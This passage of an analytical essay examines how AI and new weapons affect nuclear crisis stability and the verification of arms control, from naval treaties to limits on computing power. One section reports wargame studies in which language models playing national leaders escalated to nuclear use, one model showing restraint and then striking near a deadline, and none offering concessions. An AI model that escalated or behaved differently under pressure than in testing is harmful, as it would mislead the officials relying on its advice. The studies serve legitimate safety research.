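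These are good reasons to think a disarming strike would fail, but they do not remove the danger in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire. The model supports this point because a and q represent what governments believe. A navy that couldn't rule out transparent oceans might be alarmed even if its submarines were safe.

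Missile defence can also make striking first look safer. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a defence can stop 50. If the rival strikes first, 250 get through. If the defender strikes first and only 40 of the rival's warheads survive, the defence might stop them all. The defence barely changes b but could reduce a almost to nothing. In January 2025, President Trump announced an American missile defence programme, now called Golden Dome. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists it among the signs that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

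A leader would have to be very confident to rely on this. The defence would have to work almost perfectly in its first real use, against decoys and whatever the rival had added in the meantime. The rival can respond fairly simply by building more missiles, so a defence that does little to tempt its owner into a first strike can still provoke an arms build-up.

### Attacks on command systems

A government can also mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Klare (2020) observes in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces all plan to hit radars, missile batteries and command centres at the start of a conflict. Some of these sites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that James Acton calls entanglement. The victim cannot easily tell whether the attacker wants to blind its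 air defences or its nuclear forces.

Klare describes several ways new weapons could bring this about. Drone swarms might destroy the shared sites. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, might destroy them with little warning. Some of these missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A cyberattack might shut down an early-warning system just before an invasion. In each case q rises sharply for the victim, and the damage may leave its leaders with no way to check.

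The doubts here are more about how states would react than about the technology. India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its brief war with Pakistan in May 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). India denied having hit a nuclear site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped after four days. One case doesn't show that such attacks are safe, but it is evidence against the idea that they lead almost automatically to nuclear war. States could also reduce the overlap between their nuclear and conventional forces by giving the nuclear forces separate radars and satellites, though these cost money.

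A hidden cyberattack has the opposite effect to a visible one, because the victim feels safer than it is. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Both sides could then expect to win, which would make them bolder early in the crisis. The victim might then panic when it discovered the attack partway through.

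### Less time to decide

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames.

Time matters because it lets a government check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose that at some point in a crisis there is a 1 in 500 chance that an attack is under way. The sensors detect 99% of attacks but also give a false alarm 1% of the time. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 17%. A government that fires only when the chance reaches 40% would wait for a second, independent set of sensors. If those were just as good and detected nothing, the chance would fall back to 0.2%. A government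 with a 10% threshold would fire at the first alarm, and would be wrong about five times out of six.

New weapons could leave too little time for that second look. Hypersonic missiles probably shorten warning time less than their name suggests. An ordinary ballistic missile already flies between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and a hypersonic glider is not much faster over that distance. The glider flies lower, so ground radar detects it later, but satellites can still detect the launch. The time pressure is worse between neighbouring countries and for command posts within range of missiles based nearby.

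AI could give leaders more time to decide by analysing sensor data faster than people can, and Rendall and colleagues allow that it might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. The Arms Control Association is more worried about how leaders would use it. People under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. AI might also give a commander a list of responses that omits a more imaginative way out of the crisis. Petrov had reasons to distrust his system, which was new and had known faults, but an officer might find it harder to overrule a system with a long record of being right.

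### Drones that act without an order

Autonomous weapons add a danger that these calculations leave out, since they could start or widen a fight before any leader decides to. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. For example, two navies might patrol a disputed strait with autonomous drones that are allowed to fire if fired upon. If one drone mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and shoots, the other side's drones would respond within seconds, and both governments would learn of the battle after it had begun.

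Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that nobody could test in advance how rivals' software would interact, because rivals will not test their systems together. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame might be enough to set off the interaction. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) calls the result a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, in which American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges have since adopted rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that there is no referee to halt a war. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the flash war as one of several ways analysts expect AI to be destabilising.

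Michael Horowitz agreed in 2019 that speed could tempt a state to strike first if it feared losing a machine-speed war before it could respond. But armed forces want weapons that do what commanders intend, which gives them a reason not to deploy systems that might start a war by themselves. He stressed how uncertain everyone was about what these weapons would be able to do. A rival can't inspect the software, so it may assume the worst.

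Nothing like a flash war has yet occurred, but automated weapons have made fatal mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which can select and engage targets largely by themselves, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Those mistakes happened on one side of a war already under way, and people stopped them from spreading.

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of military drones so far. Most of the drones have had human pilots who choose the target. Both sides jam the radio links, so manufacturers have added software that locks on to the pilot's chosen target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian units have also used software that lets a few drones divide up an attack after a person has approved it. Autonomy has therefore grown mainly because it solves a practical problem, which suggests that armies will adopt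 more of it even if they like human control.

The clearest test of escalation came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Some of the bombers were types that can carry nuclear weapons. Human pilots flew the drones, with software to help if the connection failed. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites that would hamper its nuclear forces, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. However, bombers are the least important part of Russia's ability to retaliate, so anyone planning a first strike would still have faced nearly the same retaliation. A similar attack on missile submarines in port would have been a much harder test.

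Drones can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing a projected 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leaders may find it easier to let an incident pass if nobody has died. But they may also be more willing to send drones into dangerous places because no crew is at risk, which would produce more incidents. Evidence from the war in Ukraine cannot settle which effect is larger, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they adopted these weapons, and the worry about a flash war is that drones would start one.

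### Crises played by language models

Armed forces are also starting to use AI to advise people, and several researchers have tested what advice it might give by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be safe and helpful.

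Those models are long out of date, and their tendency to escalate depended partly on their instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the game with two changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with three newer models. Every model led a nuclear superpower against each of the other two and against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent saw the action but not that it was unintended.

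At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear threats, which are threats against the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. The models differed a good deal:

| Share of its games in which a model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
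| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, with no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. In a different game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making threats it didn't carry out might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat.

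After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, however badly it was losing. Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing, and not only on the structure of the crisis. Two copies of Claude, each of which found the other's threats believable, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

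The change in GPT-5.2 is the most useful finding, because it suggests that a model that seems restrained in testing may behave quite differently under time pressure. The overall rate of nuclear use is much less informative, because the rules rewarded aggression. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction counted only if both sides launched everything on the same turn. A player could therefore win with a nuclear strike, which real leaders doubt is possible. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with different scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

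Real leaders also have something to lose. Payne suggests that intense fear partly restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, whereas a model reasons about nuclear war in the abstract. Leaders have advisers who disagree with them, and they can stop to sleep or make a telephone call. Payne reports that earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts who played the same crisis between the United States and China. Nobody proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war, so the results bear more directly on what a model might recommend to a tired official. The models' tendency not to suggest any concession is worrying in that role.

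Games with human players show some of the same pressures. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players know that nobody will die, so these exercises are better evidence about which beliefs push people towards force than about how often real governments would use it.

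### Promises to keep humans in charge

Governments have so far dealt with the most extreme of these dangers mainly by making promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over that decision.

The two countries returned to the subject in May 2026, when their leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told officials to set up a channel for further talks (CNAS, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions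 made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 pledge because it covers all military decisions, not just nuclear ones. Taken literally, it would rule out the autonomous drones in the strait. But without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each shot or just switching the system on. The Arms Control Association likewise complains that the wider consensus on keeping a "human in the loop" has no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to account.

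A strong state gives up little by promising not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, because a government that trusts its submarines to retaliate gains little from automating them. A weak state gives up more. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. Rendall and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that are losing ground. Payne cites some experimental evidence that automated nuclear threats are more credible because they reduce human control. A rival's deployment would make a weak state fear a disarming strike, and that state might therefore see automated retaliation as its best deterrent.

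A pledge about the final decision also doesn't cover most of the steps before it. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles, although they have made no formal commitment. It argues that the military effects of AI depend more on how organisations use it than on any single model. A president with six minutes to choose from three options listed by a computer would still satisfy the pledge. The Arms Control Association therefore wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to discuss automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use.

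Klare would add a promise between states not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Acton, whom he quotes, concedes that nobody could verify compliance in the traditional way, but argues that each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate. That seems optimistic, because a state that failed to notice an intrusion would keep trusting both the promise and its own warning screens.

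## Why arms control breaks down, and when it has held

A promise that neither side can check, such as a pledge to stay out of a rival's nuclear command systems, lasts only as long as each side trusts the other. Most arms control treaties therefore depend on verification, or ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Many negotiations have failed because the parties could not agree on how to verify compliance.

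Rivals ought to want arms control treaties. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and that rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome of an arms race without paying for the race. They argue that rivals fail to do so because an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also help the inspecting state to attack. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

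### The inspection trade-off

In their model, one state (call it the builder) might arm in secret, and another (the inspector) wants to prevent this. Trying to arm costs the builder k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the inspector detects it with probability τ. A deal spares both states the cost of an arms race or a war, and the inspector can use this saving, S, to reward the builder for complying. The builder complies if

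δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is the discount factor and G is how much better off the builder would be with the new weapons than if the inspector caught it. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the inspector stops paying if it detects the attempt or if the new weapons appear. The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating.

Let δ be 0.9, λ 0.2, k 0.1, G 6 and S 2. The builder then complies if the inspector would detect a failed attempt at least 43% of the time. If spies and satellites can detect attempts that often, the two states can sign a treaty without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, which may teach the inspector how to fight the builder more effectively. If they do, the inspector will demand more from the deal, leaving less to reward the builder. In a simplified version, if inspections add 0.5 to what the inspector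 could get by fighting, S falls to 1.5 and the required chance of detection rises to 66%. If they add 1, no deal is possible even with certain detection.

Iraq was in roughly this position before the American invasion of 2003. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but to prove this it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the most revealing visits, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

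Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is too confident, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam might not have settled for disarming him. But Iraq's behaviour is a good reason not to treat refusing inspections as proof of cheating.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles with inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead limited permanent monitoring to one missile plant on each side. A sensor there could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto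 and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three settings: Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off was therefore present in some very expensive races, but it did not necessarily cause all the spending.

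### Which technologies are hardest to control

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. If outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, inspectors have to look more closely. If a technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

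| Technology | Telling military from civilian uses | How deeply mixed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy | Little | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Warships | Easy | Deeply | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | Hard | Little | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | Deeply | A ban without inspectors |
| Drones since 2006 | Hard | Deeply | No agreement |
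| AI | Hard | Increasingly deeply | Vaynman and Volpe expect none |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. They learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, it worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets, but it did not say that they would endanger its other defences. Its officials also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

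Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two difficulties a "dead zone" for arms control. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans insisted was harmless but struggled to prove. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

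This pattern fits the theory, but it rests on few cases. Only five of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied fall in the dead zone. AI is not one of the 24, because they left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, so its place in the table is a forecast.

Vaynman's two papers also explain the 1972 missile limits differently. The superpowers had failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the United States wanted inspections, but in 1972 they agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since better photographs are of little use if the two kinds of rocket look alike. For AI, better sensors may not help much unless military systems also become visibly different from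 civilian ones.

### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, with no ship above 35,000 tons, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a ban on new fortifications at many of the Pacific bases from which an American or British fleet might attack it.

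The treaty did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty thought that spies and newspapers would reveal any large violation. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because reservists and civilian planes could quickly become military forces. Britain resisted such inspections. The Admiralty feared they would expose how far its war stocks had run down, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

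The naval limits worked well for some years. Governments scrapped ships and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty capped the size of each cruiser without capping the number, so the navies began competing in cruisers instead. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cap on numbers, but another succeeded in 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, a violation that spies could not easily detect.

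The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, many Japanese admirals resented their country's smaller share. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the 1930 agreement approved, and an assassin shot him soon afterwards. Opponents of the limits gradually drove supporters out of influential navy posts. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and demanded a fleet equal to the American and British ones. According to UK Parliament records, Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, with effect at the end of 1936.

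American and British leaders did little to save the naval limits because they expected to win a new race. By the mid-1930s, many politicians also thought that building warships would help end the Depression, whereas politicians in the 1920s had thought that cutting naval budgets would bring prosperity.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 they suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West wanted to send spies, then made a similar offer in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to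 seven visits a year.

The gap looked small enough to bridge. That April the American and British ambassadors proposed a fixed total of inspections, spread over seven years. The newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* put the total at 30, or slightly more than four a year. But on 15 July Khrushchev told Western negotiators that he would permit no inspections, as the State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records. The two sides instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where a ban needed no inspectors. They continued testing underground for almost three more decades.

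Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical answer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* supports this, reporting that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

A calculation shows why they could disagree. Suppose there are 50 ambiguous tremors a year, and inspectors visit some of them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three visits have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are secret tests, three visits have a 50% chance of finding at least one and seven have an 81% chance. Three visits might therefore deter a country from carrying out a long series of tests, but not from carrying out just one. Someone who thought that one secret test could change the balance of power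 would have considered even seven visits too few.

### The treaty that banned germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Trager (2022) suggests in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that governments accepted the treaty without monitoring because they did not think the weapons were very useful in battle.

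The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Cross and Carus describe a programme that lasted more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to assess it correctly the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Even the deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 didn't settle the matter, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

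Inspectors might not have found it. Cross and Carus consider germ weapons research almost indistinguishable from civilian science, although a large programme leaves traces such as special military units and training exercises. In the 1990s governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The treaty still has no inspectors.

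Trager argues that the treaty banning germ weapons was useful even though the Soviet Union broke it, because it made the weapons shameful and scientists could no longer admit to working on them. If Cross and Carus are right that states avoid germ weapons mostly because the weapons lack military value, the treaty held best among countries that had little reason to break it.

### Withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

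The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for defences against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty's purpose was to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration also hoped to gain an advantage from the treaty, and that policymakers usually have several aims at once.

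Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check each other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The checks had exposed a serious breach, and the treaty survived it.

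The United States withdrew legally from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. Those enemies were not parties to the treaty, so Russian compliance could not have addressed the problem.

Russia responded to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The immediate damage was limited, because START II had never entered into force and the two presidents had just signed a different treaty to reduce their arsenals. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as a response to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway,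 but a lawful withdrawal can frighten a rival as much as cheating does if the rival thinks it threatens its ability to retaliate.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed their weapons.

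The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks about weapons the treaty left out, such as short-range nuclear weapons and new types of Russian weapons. Relations broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia refused to resume inspections that August and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it promised to respect the numerical limits.

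New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House attributes this to the war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal was too small while China was also building up its nuclear forces. It doubts that the Cold War model of two-sided treaties can work for three large nuclear powers. In May 2026, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document.

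### Four kinds of failure

| Agreement | Checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Spies and newspapers | Competition moved to cruisers, then Japanese politics changed |
| Full test ban, 1963 | Inspections, number disputed | The two sides never agreed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
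| New START | Satellites, data and inspections | Relations collapsed and the treaty expired |

A treaty can fail because someone cheats, because a member withdraws, because a new technology falls outside its terms, or because the politics behind it collapse. Better inspections help directly only with cheating. Germany claimed that the new technology it used at Ypres, gas released from cylinders, fell outside the 1899 declaration on projectiles. The American and Soviet limits of 1972 also left out a new technology. They capped the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries then added thousands of warheads by fitting several to a missile, without breaking the agreement.

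The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is so eager to protect negotiations that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements its opponents ignore. The Soviet germ programme is good evidence for this, since the United States raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk but did little to punish Moscow. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the INF Treaty are evidence against it. Washington pressed its complaint about the radar until Moscow gave way, and it withdrew from the treaty, although both took years.

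The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that states can agree to limit weapons only when they hardly need to. The end of the naval limits fits his view, but the INF Treaty fits it less well, since its negotiation began during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can lead enemies to cooperate. The Soviet Union accepted inspections it had long resisted after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, but in Japan political upheaval worked against cooperation.

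### How inspectors might check limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI applies mainly to inspecting the software. A treaty could instead limit the computers used to train it, which are physical objects. Governments could check compliance by counting chips, tracking how their owners use them, or inspecting data centres.

Because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, a count could start with those companies reporting every chip they sell. Inspectors could later visit random racks to confirm that the chips were still there. The count would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began, and chips made in a secret factory. It also wouldn't show what the chips were being used for, and the same chip can help design a drug or a drone.

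Accounting for computing time addresses that last problem. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later have to produce a training record that matched the fingerprints, and inspectors could test the record by repeating small parts of the training. This could catch an undeclared run on registered chips if nobody had tampered with them. It would miss a run on unregistered chips, and it might miss one split into small pieces. It would also miss a stolen model, since the thief doesn't have to train it. Adapting an existing model for military use can take far less computing than training a new one.

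Inspectors could visit large data centres to count the chips and check how they are connected. But the buildings may hold commercial secrets or run military software, so a thorough inspection would be hard to accept, and a limited one might not show what the computers are doing.

Daley considers how the United States and China might combine these checks to reduce surprise. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, but could still go ahead with it. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint office would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. This bargain is easier to accept than a cap because it is weaker. But Daley admits that a leading country that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

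He also warns that progress on one problem can worsen another. Better AI could find violations in the records, but it could also infer secrets the records were not meant to reveal. The owners would then want to disclose less, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

Cryptography might let inspectors verify that a chip was used within the rules without revealing the training method. It would serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile plant, but it would show only how someone had used the chip. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, but nobody has a comparable way to detect what harm an AI system might do. Research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

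### Why better algorithms weaken a limit on computing

Limits on computing power also weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

A limit on AI computation could be set at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in practice, would need about 8,000 years to reach that limit. A state would need about 29,000 such chips to reach it within 100 days, and they would draw some 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The table shows what happens if efficiency improves sixfold each year. The last column assumes that a country has a million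 registered chips, and that examining any chip used in the secret run would expose the run.

| Years later | Operations for an equally capable model | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 620 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 22,000 |

After three years, a secret project would need one room instead of a large building, and inspectors would have to examine more than 200 times as many chips. If the legal limit stayed at 10^26, the project could legally operate in the open. Lowering the limit each year would keep up with improving algorithms, but it would also cover more universities and ordinary companies, so inspections would involve more of the civilian secrets that make them unwelcome.

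A treaty that applied only to models trained with 10^26 operations or more would not have covered most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with many chips can also use the better algorithms and run more experiments to find the next improvement. A limit on a country's total computing power might therefore slow it down even after a limit on single training runs had stopped working. But it would also restrict every civilian use of AI, which few governments would accept.

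### Negotiations in late 2026

No government has agreed to anything this strict. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, in talks where any country can block a decision. Trager recounts that in December 2021, after eight years of talks, they barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against it. No treaty yet limits these weapons. Trager expects some powerful states to refuse both a ban and the intrusive monitoring it would need, because autonomous weapons look more useful to them than germ weapons did.

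The United States and China have promised more talks rather than limits. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, President Trump said both sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions concerns behaviour, and Vaynman and Volpe think states can regulate behaviour more easily than technology. But others may discover a violation only after it has done its damage.

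On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, but the Paris Call cannot restrain the race between the two leading countries when neither has signed it. Two weeks after the signing, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

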